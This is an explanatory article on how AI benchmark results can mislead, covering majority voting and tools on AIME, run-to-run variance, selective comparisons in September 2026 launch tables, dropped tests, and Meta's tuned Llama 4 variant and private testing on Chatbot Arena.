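With o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, OpenAI cut the vote from 64 answers to eight. By GPT-5, in August 2025, it had added scores with tools and seems to have stopped reporting scores based on votes. The smaller vote, if it had any effect, probably made the newer models look slightly worse, because accuracy tends to rise with the number of votes, while tools made them look better.

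AI News lists o4-mini's score on AIME 2025 without tools as 92.7%. According to OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini*, the model scored 99.5% when it could run programs in Python, and 100% with Python and eight votes. On 30 problems, that is an average of 2.2 mistakes without Python and 0.15 with it. A contestant normally has to find a clever argument to count the solutions to a problem, but a program can sometimes try every case. OpenAI said a computer makes the exam meaningfully easier, and warned against comparing the Python results with those of models without tools.

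The highest AIME scores published at the launches of o1 and o4-mini, 93% and 100%, came from different test conditions. The o1 score was for the 2024 contest with 1,000 answers per problem, and the o4-mini score was for the 2025 contest with Python and eight answers per problem. The 7-point difference is therefore almost useless for judging how much better the newer model was at mathematics.

### The Grok 3 chart

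The most public dispute over voting came in February 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 3. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that the model, at its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", had scored 93.3% on AIME 2025, a contest held only days earlier. Cons@64, short for consensus at 64, means a majority vote over 64 answers. xAI's chart compared this result with a one-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, and an OpenAI employee objected on X. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* collects the figures.

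| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | not given |

With one answer each, o3-mini was ahead of both Grok models. Voting over 64 answers added 16 points to Grok 3's score and put it 6.7 points ahead of o3-mini's single-answer score. It also moved Grok 3 ahead of Grok 3 mini, which had scored higher with one answer. A fair comparison would have needed a 64-vote score for o3-mini. If voting had helped o3-mini as much as it helped Grok 3 mini, o3-mini would have scored about 95%, ahead of both Grok models, but that is only a guess.

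Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, replied that xAI had copied OpenAI's own practice. OpenAI had indeed published charts with 64-vote scores. But as Data Phoenix points out, OpenAI had used them to show that o3-mini with one answer could beat the older o1 with 64. xAI instead used the extra votes to raise the score of the model it was selling.

xAI did publish the single-answer scores too, so a careful reader could find the fair comparison. Its claim to be competitive did not rest only on votes either. *Grok 3 Scales Up* notes that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on the previous year's AIME in its usual mode, without the extra computation.

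### Do votes reflect what customers get?

Customers can use the same voting method only if they pay for every answer. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* found that combining such methods raises accuracy but makes systems much less efficient.

The vote may also happen inside the product. When ARC Prize tested an early version of o3, OpenAI told ARC Prize to set the number of samples as well as the reasoning effort. xAI later sold something similar to the public. Scientific American reported that the regular version of Grok 4 cost $30 a month, while a version with multiple agents and research tools cost $300. If a product makes several attempts internally and returns one answer, a tester could record the result as pass@1. That score would accurately reflect what a buyer gets, but it would not be comparable with the pass@1 of a model that made only one attempt.

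### How much the wording of a question matters

Evaluators also word the same question differently. Epoch AI compared four software libraries that run GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions. Two of the libraries come from OpenAI.

| Library | Instruction to the model | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | 0 |
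| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, and put the letter of the answer on the last line | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as one of the four letters | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | Put the letter of the answer on the last line | 0.5 |

The libraries also differ in the system message, a general instruction that comes before the question. OpenAI's simple-evals uses a long system message for some Claude models and none for reasoning models.

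Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant, and scores varied by about as much when it repeated the test with nothing changed. That is plausible because the test has only 198 questions. At a score of 77%, the standard error of one run is 3 points, so chance alone could easily separate the best and worst of several runs by 6 points. The experiment shows that wording did not have a huge effect, though it could have missed a real difference of 2 or 3 points. Laboratories' own GPQA scores also tend to match those of outside testers, even though their prompts differ.

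*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduced four benchmarks, including MMLU, and found that prompt design changed accuracy by 5 to 9 points. The same change could raise accuracy on one type of task and lower it on another, so no single prompt was best for everything. These shifts are larger than Gemini Ultra's lead over GPT-4 under any of Google's four methods.

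These findings are compatible if the effect depends on the model and the task. An instruction to think step by step can greatly help a model that would otherwise answer immediately, but a reasoning model already thinks step by step. Epoch AI says that prompts usually matter little for modern reasoning models on simple tests, unlike for older models. It also warns that prompts can matter a lot when a model has to work through many steps with tools.

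### Luck and settings on a 30-problem test

On AIME, a model's score can vary widely between runs even when the prompt is identical. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine small open-weight models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on AIME 2024 and two other sets of mathematics problems. They ran each model 20 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a program's random choices. Scores varied by up to 15 points between seeds. Each correct answer on AIME is worth 3.3 points.

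The paper describes this variation as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points, but the upper figure cannot be right for AIME. With 30 independent answers, the standard deviation between runs can be at most 9.1 points, and the highest in the paper's results table is 8.9. The 15-point figure is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs.

The researchers then changed other conditions one at a time:

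- **Temperature:** Moving it between 0 and 1 changed scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results.
- **Top-p:** This setting limits the model to the most likely next tokens, and it changed scores by up to 8 points.
- **Hardware:** The same model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between five computer clusters, even when the researchers averaged over several seeds.
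- **Testing software:** Switching between two libraries made no difference to one model but changed another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%.
- **Prompt format:** Models did best with a prompt written for mathematics and laid out in the chat format they had seen in training. They did worst with neither.

Some of these ranges must partly reflect chance, since the researchers compared many settings on few problems. The paper recommends at least ten runs on a test this small.

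Following this advice changed the conclusions about several published improvements. The developers of OpenRS, a set of models made by giving a small DeepSeek model extra training, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on tests that included AIME. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs under the same conditions, the original model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024 and the three OpenRS models scored between 28.9% and 31.3%, which is not a significant improvement. DeepScaleR, another model built on the same base, scored 37.0%, and its improvement held up.

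The leading models' scores vary less between runs on AIME, mainly because they get nearly everything right. For a model that averages 99.5%, the standard deviation between runs on 30 problems is at most 1.3 points. For a model that averages 77%, like Grok 3 with one answer per problem, it could be as high as 7.7 points. xAI's 77.3% isn't a whole number of problems out of 30, so it was presumably an average over several runs, which would reduce this variation.

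### Why votes and tools matter more

The prompt's wording matters little when the model already understands the task, reasons at length without being told to, and gives its answer in a form that the marking software can read. Taking a vote over repeated attempts helps most on problems that the model solves often but not reliably. That explains why 64 votes added 16 points to Grok 3's score, while eight votes added only half a point to o4-mini's 99.5%.

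Tools can change what a task requires. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* found that o4-mini scored 74% on MatSciBench, a materials science benchmark, with tools and 38% without them. Many engineering problems require long calculations, in which a model can easily make mistakes that a program avoids. The effect is smaller where calculation is not the main difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many subjects, o4-mini scored 17.7% with Python and web browsing and 14.3% without tools, according to AI News.

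Even small effects can decide a ranking when the models are close. Lambert's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* describes as tiny the benchmark gaps between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were released in the same week of February 2026. A score labeled as using tools is therefore most useful if the label names them, because a Python interpreter helps with arithmetic, while a browser lets the model look up facts or even the answers.

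Launch tables in 2026 do not always make test conditions easy to check. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* examined xAI's August 2026 table for Grok 4.6, which gives the effort level beside the names of xAI's models. For other companies' models, xAI used the best self-reported or publicly available score, according to a footnote. This rule is generous to rivals, but it selects the highest score regardless of test conditions. A result with tools could therefore appear beside one without them, and readers could not tell the difference unless each score was labelled.

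## Launch tables of September 2026: which tests and rivals appear

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each released a model and published a table of its benchmark scores. A launch table can mislead readers even if every score in it is genuine, because the laboratory also chooses the tests, the rivals and the source of each rival's score. The companies' choices overlapped very little. Meta's table has eleven rows, but only three of its tests (DeepSWE, OSWorld 2.0 and AutomationBench) also appear in both Anthropic's system card and OpenAI's table. The companies apparently did not all use the same tasks for the last two.

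### Four scores on DeepSWE

DeepSWE, a coding benchmark from the data company Datacurve, has 113 long tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch, so models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training. A program grades each solution by how the code behaves. On Datacurve's public leaderboard, every model uses the same plain harness, mini-swe-agent, and attempts the full set four times. A company testing its own model can use a different harness or number of attempts. The tasks also work with products such as Claude Code and Codex, according to Harbor, a framework for running benchmarks.

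| Model | Score | What is known about the run | Source of rivals' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67.4% | Anthropic's own test; maximum effort, five runs, harness not named | no rivals listed |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.7% | agrees with the public leaderboard's 74% at high effort | public leaderboard |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 75.4% | Meta's own test; maximum effort, mini-swe-agent | public leaderboard |
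| GPT-6 Astra | 74.1% | OpenAI's own test; best result at any effort, harness not named | Anthropic for Fable 5.1, apparently the leaderboard for the rest |

The details for Fable 5.1 come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those for GPT-6 Astra come from OpenAI's launch post. Tenten's *Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 75.4* (2026) summarises Meta's method document, and Marie's *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (2026) summarises Google's.

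The top three scores are practically tied. The gap between 73.7% and 75.4% is about two of the 113 tasks. A single run at 74% has a standard error of 4.1 points. Even if all of that error came from random variation between runs, averaging four runs would reduce it only to 2.1 points. Fable 5.1's low score is harder to attribute to luck, because it is nine tasks behind Muse Spark 1.3.

Anthropic blames the marking for Fable 5.1's DeepSWE score. It says the hidden tests often fit only one reference solution, and that the model failed some ambiguous tasks by doing more than they required, such as adding checks on the program's input. Datacurve says it designed the tests to avoid this problem. Anthropic may be right about the tasks it reviewed, but its older Claude Opus 5 scored about 74% on the same benchmark. A company also has more reason to look for unfair failures by its own model than for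 unfair passes.

Leaderboard scores can change too. *DeepSWE Benchmark updated with GLM 5.2 and updated results for other models*, a copy of the leaderboard after a June update, gives Gemini 3.5 Flash a score of 37% at medium effort. An earlier version gave it 28% at the same effort.

Meta's winning score came from an effort setting that customers could not yet use. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reported that the "max reasoning" version would follow later, and Tenten says Meta wanted more safety testing first. Meta has since released it. The setting makes a large difference on some tests. IntuitionLabs' *Meta Muse Spark 1.3 Multimodal Reasoning Evaluation Guide* (2026) gives the model's OSWorld 2.0 score as 66.9% at max and 57.2% at xhigh, the next level down. GPT-5.6 Sol's score in Meta's table, 62.7%, is between the two.

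### How a mixed table can favour its publisher

Companies seldom test every rival themselves. According to Marie, Google uses rivals' self-reported scores unless it notes otherwise. Google DeepMind gave the same rule for an earlier model, Gemini 3 Deep Think, and tested rivals itself only where it found no self-reported or leaderboard score. Under Meta's *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, written for the first model in that series, each rival gets the better of its self-reported score and the score from Meta's own re-run. Tenten says that for Muse Spark 1.3, Meta chose the highest comparable score from its own tests, official leaderboards and rivals' publications.

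These rules are reasonable, because a developer usually knows best how to run its own model. Marie points out that quoting the developer's score can be fairer than re-running the model in an unfamiliar harness. But a laboratory may test its new model with the newest harness, a tuned prompt and the highest effort, while a rival's score comes from an older test without those advantages.

FrontierCode, a coding benchmark from the company Cognition, fails a solution that changes files outside the scope of the task, even if the change is useful. Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 lost points this way and that an instruction to be brief reduced the extra changes, but it published the score from a run without that instruction. OpenAI's table has the same score for Fable 5.1, but OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra with a message telling it to avoid "unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity". OpenAI discloses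 the message, which resembles one it uses in Codex, and says it did not optimise the message for the test. On the main set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.3% and Fable 5.1 scored 50.9%. This gap is weak evidence of a difference between the models, because only GPT-6 Astra received a warning about the mistake that the benchmark penalises.

Different ways of counting technical failures can create a similar gap. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 76.2% on the public leaderboard for Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 office and web tasks, while Anthropic measured 79.9%. In 11 of the 324 attempts behind the leaderboard score, the test harness produced no work, and the leaderboard counts these as failures. Without them, the two scores differ by no more than the normal variation between runs. A laboratory that compared its own run, free of technical failures, with a rival's leaderboard score could therefore gain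 about three points without having a better model.

Sometimes a rival has two valid scores. Anthropic offers the same model as Fable 5.1, which blocks some requests in biology and cybersecurity, and as Mythos 5.1, which blocks fewer but is available only to vetted customers. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks include computational biology, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. OpenAI lists the Fable score beside 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra, which puts OpenAI ahead of Anthropic, but the Mythos score would have reversed that order. Using Fable makes sense because most customers can buy only that version, but OpenAI discloses in a footnote that it used Mythos scores in two other rows.

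Re-running a rival's model can also change the comparison. In HealthBench Professional, a second AI model marks the answers. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.8 as the marker and reported 63.3% for Fable 5. OpenAI retested Fable 5 with GPT-5.4 as the marker and got 60.9%, so GPT-6 Astra's 63.4% was ahead by 2.5 points instead of 0.1. OpenAI says it followed the benchmark's intended procedure, and OpenAI was right to use the same marker for every model in the row. Comparing GPT-6 Astra's score with Anthropic's score for Fable 5 would be unfair, since Anthropic's marker might have given GPT-6 Astra a different score.

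### Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 tests whether a model can operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. It has 108 long tasks and gives partial credit for each stage completed. Four different partial-credit scores for Claude Opus 5 are in circulation.

| Score | Where it appears | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 68.3% | Meta's table | apparently an earlier version |
| 70.2% | OpenAI's table | August 2026 version, only tasks that work offline |
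| 75.4% | Anthropic's system card and Google's table | August 2026 version with later corrections |
| 77.7% | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | version not labelled |

Meta's figure probably comes from the leaderboard in Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0*. Snorkel AI, which helped develop the benchmark, lists a run in which Opus 5 earned 68.31% partial credit and fully completed 31.43% of tasks. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.3* reports the same two figures, rounded, and its scores for GPT-5.6 Sol also match Snorkel AI's. According to Marie, Google copied its 75.4% from Anthropic's announcement.

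The corrected tasks probably explain most of the gap between Opus 5's scores of 68.3% and 75.4%. Steel.dev, a site that collects benchmark results, lists 66.1% for Claude Fable 5, from the system card that Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July. The unchanged model scored 72.9% when Anthropic re-ran it on the corrected August tasks. That is a rise of 6.8 points, almost the same as the 7.1-point difference for Opus 5. Anthropic warns that the new results are not directly comparable with those from earlier versions.

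In Meta's table, Muse Spark 1.3 is 1.4 points behind Opus 5. Snorkel AI's leaderboard also lists Muse Spark 1.3 at 69.6%, but that is 8.1 points behind its higher result for Opus 5. If those two runs used the same tasks, Meta's model was much further behind than Meta's table suggests.

OpenAI left Fable 5.1's score blank on this test because Anthropic had changed the tasks and the grading. That is a proper reason, but readers of the table would not know that Anthropic had published a score of 77.9%, higher than the 72.6% OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra. The two models can be roughly compared through Opus 5, which appears in both companies' results. Fable 5.1 beat Opus 5 by 2.5 points on Anthropic's tasks, and GPT-6 Astra beat it by 2.4 points on OpenAI's. This suggests that the two models were about equal, although OpenAI's post calls GPT-6 Astra the world's best computer use model.

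### Public and private tasks on AutomationBench

AutomationBench, from the software company Zapier, asks a model to complete office workflows in a simulated company. Anthropic and OpenAI both list Opus 5 at 26.9%, but Meta lists it at 50.3%. Anthropic took its figure from the benchmark's official leaderboard, which uses private tasks. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes 600 public tasks for research and a separate private set of more than 600 for evaluation. Meta probably used the public tasks, since IntuitionLabs says the benchmark in Meta's tests has 600 workflows.

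GPT-5.6 Sol's score is also higher in Meta's table, at 46.7% compared with 19.6% in Anthropic's system card. Two companies' models gained 23 and 27 points, so the cause is probably the test rather than how Meta ran one particular model. The public tasks may be easier, or models may have seen some of them in training. A different harness or scoring rule could also have contributed.

Muse Spark 1.3 scored 49.6% in Meta's table and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in OpenAI's, but Opus 5's results on both sets of tasks suggest that Meta's model is not better. Opus 5 narrowly beat Muse Spark 1.3 on Meta's tasks but was 14.5 points behind GPT-6 Astra on the private ones.

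### Which rivals each company chose

| Company | Other companies' models in the table | Rows its new model leads |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (summary table) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 of the 8 rows with a score for Sol |
| Google | Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra | 8 of 14 rows |
| Meta | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 4 of 11 rows |
| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5.1, Fable 5 and Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 21 of the 27 rows with a rival's score |

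The Google figures come from Vellum, a company that sells AI development tools. Neither Google nor Meta included a Fable model in its table, although Fable 5 had been available since June, so buyers could not see how close the new models were to the best available. Comparing the new models with Opus 5 was still reasonable, because Fable is Anthropic's most expensive line and Google and Meta were selling cheaper models. Fable 5.1 was also only a day old when Meta released Muse Spark 1.3.

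At an earlier launch, on 9 July, Meta said that Muse Spark 1.1 beat older OpenAI and Anthropic models on some tests, but did not say how it compared with their latest ones (Fortune, 2026). Timing explains only part of this omission. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, so Meta could hardly have included it, but Anthropic's Fable 5 had been out for about a month and was ahead of Meta's model on one coding leaderboard.

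OpenAI's table includes models from Anthropic and Google but none from Meta. With a Meta column, GPT-6 Astra would have lost the lead in two rows. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 scored 75.4% on DeepSWE, compared with 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On the longest version of MRCR, which tests whether a model can find details in a very long text, Meta reported 98.1% and OpenAI 96.3%. The two companies appear to have used the same version of MRCR, because they reported identical scores for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI published its table only a day after Meta's, so timing may also explain the omission.

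### Forty rows in OpenAI's table

OpenAI's table, in a copy from two days after launch, has 40 rows.

| Type of row | Number |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra leads at least one rival company's model | 21 |
| GPT-6 Astra ties with a rival | 1 |
| A rival leads | 5 |
| No score for any other company's model | 13 |

Three of GPT-6 Astra's five losses are small. It trails Claude Fable 5 by 0.4 and 0.2 points on the two versions of FrontierCode, and Opus 5 by 1.1 points on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents. The other two losses, both to Fable 5.1, are larger. Astra scored 57.2% against 65.0% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 61.2 against 65.7 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index.

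Eight rows are labelled internal, so outsiders cannot run those tests. Four of them include a rival's score, and GPT-6 Astra leads in all four. Internal tests have an advantage, because other companies cannot train on them. OpenAI built the recent ExploitBench tasks for a similar reason, because models might have learned about older flaws in training. But a developer that measures its models on the same internal test for months may tune them to it, and readers cannot check whether the tasks or the marking favour the developer's own model.

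A laboratory's model doesn't always score highest on the laboratory's own internal test. Meta published results from its internal test of how well models follow instructions, in which Muse Spark 1.3 scored 57.8, behind Opus 5 at 59.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5.

GPT-6 Astra leads 21 of the 27 rows that include a rival, but this count cannot prove that OpenAI chose its tests to win. The model may simply have been the best on most tests. OpenAI might have run 27 such tests and published them all, or it might have run 42, won half, and left out 15 of those it did not win. The published table would be the same in both cases. To tell the difference, an outsider would need a list of every test OpenAI ran, or of the tests it had committed to before seeing the results.

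GPT-6 Astra leads most of the rows for individual tests but trails a rival on both indices that Artificial Analysis compiled. This is some evidence that OpenAI's selection of tests favoured its model more than an outsider's would have. The evidence is not strong, because Epoch AI's index narrowly put GPT-6 Astra first and OpenAI printed both unfavourable results.

OpenAI's table omits GDPval-AA v2, an Artificial Analysis benchmark of professional work that uses tasks OpenAI created. Anthropic, Google and Meta all reported scores on it that week, and Anthropic says that Fable 5.1 held the top two places on the benchmark's leaderboard at different effort levels.

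### Why cells are blank

Most of the likely reasons why the 13 rows have no rival scores are innocent. Three rows are tests of biology and medicinal chemistry, and OpenAI explains that Fable 5 and 5.1 refuse most of the questions in them. That explains the empty cells for Fable, but not for Opus 5 or Gemini. Two rows involve Auto-review, OpenAI's own system for checking an agent's actions, which rival models do not normally use. Four use cybersecurity tasks, where a rival's safeguards could interfere. The remaining four cover sheet music, hallucinations and two lengths of MRCR. Meta ran MRCR on its own model, so labs other than OpenAI can use the test, but Meta's table has no Claude scores for it either.

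Published scores depend on how the laboratory handles refusals. When safeguards stopped Fable 5.1 on an OSWorld 2.0 task, Anthropic scored the task as zero. On most other benchmarks, a different Claude model took over the blocked tasks, so those scores partly reflect that model's performance. Counting refusals as failures makes sense for measuring what customers get, but not for measuring the model's underlying ability.

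Cost is a weaker excuse for a large laboratory. Snorkel AI estimates that Claude Opus 4.7 costs about $36 per task on OSWorld 2.0, or roughly $3,900 for one run of all 108 tasks and $19,000 for five. Such sums add up over 40 tests and several rivals, but they are small for a company that trains leading models. Staff time and deadlines probably constrain it more. On the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, for example, the strongest models often work for close to 20 hours on one task.

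Fable 5.1 came out two days before GPT-6 Astra and has a score in only 17 of the 40 rows, compared with 23 each for Fable 5 and Opus 5. Some Fable 5.1 results, including one for ARC-AGI-3, did not exist yet. But OpenAI ran its own tests of Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional and some internal tasks, so two days was enough for at least a few comparisons.

A missing score can also make a lead look larger. On the original ExploitBench tasks, OpenAI lists 100% for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for Opus 5, but no score for the newer Claude model, Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had already reported that Mythos 5.1 did substantially better than Opus 5 on this test, so including it would have narrowed the gap.

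### What Anthropic's summary left out

Anthropic's system card is over 200 pages long, and most readers will look only at its summary table. The 67.4% on DeepSWE and the FrontierCode result are in the body but not in that table. On FrontierCode, Anthropic says Fable 5.1 scored slightly below the older Fable 5.

Anthropic's other choices suggest that these two omissions were not an attempt to hide bad results. The summary also leaves out CursorBench and FrontierSWE v2, two coding tests on which Fable 5.1 did better than every model Anthropic compared it with, and it includes several tests on which an older Claude model did better, such as SWE-bench Multimodal, where Opus 5 beat Fable 5.1 by 59.4% to 54.7%. The system card also explains at length why Fable 5.1 did worse on FrontierCode at higher effort. The omissions still matter because most people will never see a weak result that is missing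 from the summary, even if the company discloses it in full elsewhere.

### Tests that disappear between releases

Comparing a company's releases can show which tests it has dropped. R&D World (2026) collected the scores that Anthropic published with Fable 5 in June. By September, Anthropic's results no longer included SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld-Verified or the web research test BrowseComp, and a newer version had replaced Terminal-Bench 2.1.

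| Test in June | Fable 5's score | Test in September | Fable 5's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.0% | SWE-bench Pro (also used in June) | 80% |
| OSWorld-Verified | 85.0% | OSWorld 2.0 | 72.9% partial credit, 36.1% fully completed |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.3% | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 42.0% |

Anthropic had good reasons to make these changes. A model that already scores 95% has little room to improve, and SWE-bench Verified had known flaws. The same model scored lower on the harder replacements, so the switch did not make Anthropic's results look better. Anthropic also re-ran its older models on the new tests, which let readers compare generations. Outside evaluators replace tests for similar reasons. Artificial Analysis switched from SWE-Bench Pro to DeepSWE in two of its indices, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*.

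BrowseComp is a less obvious case. It was becoming saturated by June, when Anthropic reported 88.0% for Mythos 5 working alone and 93.3% for a team of agents. Anthropic later dropped the test. OpenAI kept it in September, when its new model, GPT-6 Astra, led with 91.5%, narrowly ahead of Opus 5 at 90.8%.

Keeping an old test can hide a large difference between models. In September, Meta still used Terminal-Bench 2.1, on which GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8% and Opus 5 scored 86.7%. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reported 52.3% for Opus 5, and the public leaderboard listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 37.3%. Sol was 2 points ahead on the old version and 15 points behind on the new one. Muse Spark 1.3 tied with Sol on the old version, but a buyer can infer very little from that about how it would do on the harder tasks.

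## Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena: publishing the best of many variants

When a laboratory launches a model, it chooses which tests to include in its table of scores. On Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by public vote, it can also test many versions of the model privately and publish the score of only one. In April 2025 Meta advertised a near-top rank for its new model, Llama 4 Maverick, but it had obtained that rank with a different version from the one people could download.

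### How votes become a rating

Researchers from Berkeley and other universities launched Chatbot Arena in May 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the voting. A visitor types a question, and the site chooses two models and shows their answers, labelled only A and B. The visitor votes for A, for B, for a tie or for "both are bad", and only then learns the models' names. The site has no answer key, so the rating measures which answers people prefer, but Chiang, Zheng and colleagues found in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that the public's votes agreed well with those of expert raters.

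A plain win percentage would reward a model for meeting weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for contests between pairs, and finds the set of ratings that makes the recorded votes most probable. If two models have ratings R_A and R_B, and ties are ignored, the expected chance that A wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose A has a rating of 1300 and B has 1200. A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)) of the votes, or 64%. With a lead of only 10 points, A should win 51.4%. A model can therefore pass several close rivals on the leaderboard with a gain that voters would hardly notice.

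### Two versions of Maverick

Meta's launch announcement, quoted in Willison's *llama 4*, advertised an "experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". LMArena was then the name of the site's operator, and Elo is an older rating system that the Arena first used. The score put Maverick second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. The Arena then added the version that Meta had actually released. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version ranked 32nd by 12 April.

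The fall of 30 places probably exaggerates the difference in quality. The Decoder noted that models' scores often differed only marginally, and that even the older Qwen 2.5 ranked above the widely used Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Meta first said that it experimented with all kinds of versions and that the one on the Arena was optimised for chat, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. A few weeks later, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said it had been "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version of Maverick that could rank near the top, and that the released version had no such tuning (quoted in Willison, 2025). He meant this as a criticism of the Arena, but it also explains the difference between the two ranks.

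As heise online points out, no rule specifically forbade customised models. Meta had also put "Experimental" in the model's name, but readers could not tell from that word that the downloadable model might do much worse. The Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles (head-to-head votes) and promised to change its policies. In a statement reprinted by Willison (2025), it said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to appeal to voters.

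### Counting the private tests

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 anonymous models on the Arena before the Llama 4 launch. The audit combined records of about 2 million battles and covered 243 public models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena. They disclosed this and said they began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in few battles.

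The Arena removes private tests from the data it releases, so the researchers had to find them on the site. From January to March 2025 they ran a program that collected 5,864 battles and asked the anonymous models who they were. The answers pointed to 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. The researchers found another 16 from Meta on the Arena's separate leaderboard for questions about images, bringing Meta's total to 43.

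A model's answer about which company made it is not always correct. Answers from the Arena's own experimental systems, which pass each question to another company's model, named OpenAI or Google as the maker. Some of the 27 attributions to Meta rest on only one or two answers. The three months also came just before a Meta launch, so they may not show how Meta usually compares with its rivals. A few wrong attributions would not change the finding that Meta tested many variants, though some variants with different labels may have been the same model. Cohere submitted one model under two labels as an experiment.

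The researchers could not see the private models' scores. They showed that Meta could have picked the highest of 27 scores, but not that it did.

### What 27 attempts are worth

Singh and colleagues calculate that a rating based on n votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 347/√n points. With 3,000 votes, that is 6.3 points. If all 27 variants are equally good, the earlier formula for publishing the best of several runs shows that the highest score will on average exceed the true rating by 2.0 times this amount, or about 13 points. From that score, one would expect the winner to beat an identical, accurately rated model in about 52% of votes.

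The paper's own formula, 6.3 × √(2 ln 27), gives 16 points, which is too high because its approximation is inaccurate for so few variants.

Thirteen points of luck might move a model up a few places, but could not have moved Maverick from 32nd to second. The researchers' live experiments in March 2025 show roughly how many places a few points are worth. They submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. They also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had been candidates for release. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Most of Maverick's advantage must therefore have come from the tuning that Zuckerberg described.

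Real variants are seldom equally good, so the researchers also simulated a family of models whose true ratings varied around 1200. Testing 20 of them and keeping the best raised the expected score by about 50 points. Most of such a gain can be real. Suppose the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each variant gets 3,000 votes. The highest score will on average be 42 points above the family's average, with about 38 of those points reflecting voters' real preference for that variant and only about 4 due to luck.

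The 4 points are an error in the rating, while the 38 are an accurate measurement of one variant. Those 38 points mislead only if the laboratory releases a different variant, as Meta did, or if people assume the Arena's voters represent users in general. Comparing the winner with a rival that had only one candidate is also uneven, because the winner's laboratory had 27 chances to find a version that suited the Arena.

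### Who gets the voting data

Private tests also give laboratories data, because a company can see any visitor's question that the Arena sends to a model on the company's own servers. Singh and colleagues estimated each provider's share of this data from the number of battles its models appeared in.

| Provider or group | Estimated share of Arena data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
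| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

The Arena also showed some models far more often than others. On their busiest days in the researchers' sample, single models from OpenAI and Google each took part in about 34% of battles, while the highest figure for the non-profit Allen AI was 3.4%. These daily rates are rough because each comes from only 100 to 200 battles, but chance could not produce a tenfold difference. The researchers found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the Arena listed only 47 as retired. Open models were more likely to disappear this way.

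Training on old Arena questions can help a developer prepare for new ones. Of the questions Cohere's models received through the Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. To measure how much the data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, changing only the share of Arena data in the training mix. They then used GPT-4o to compare each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the Arena.

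| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| none | 23.5% | 66.5% |
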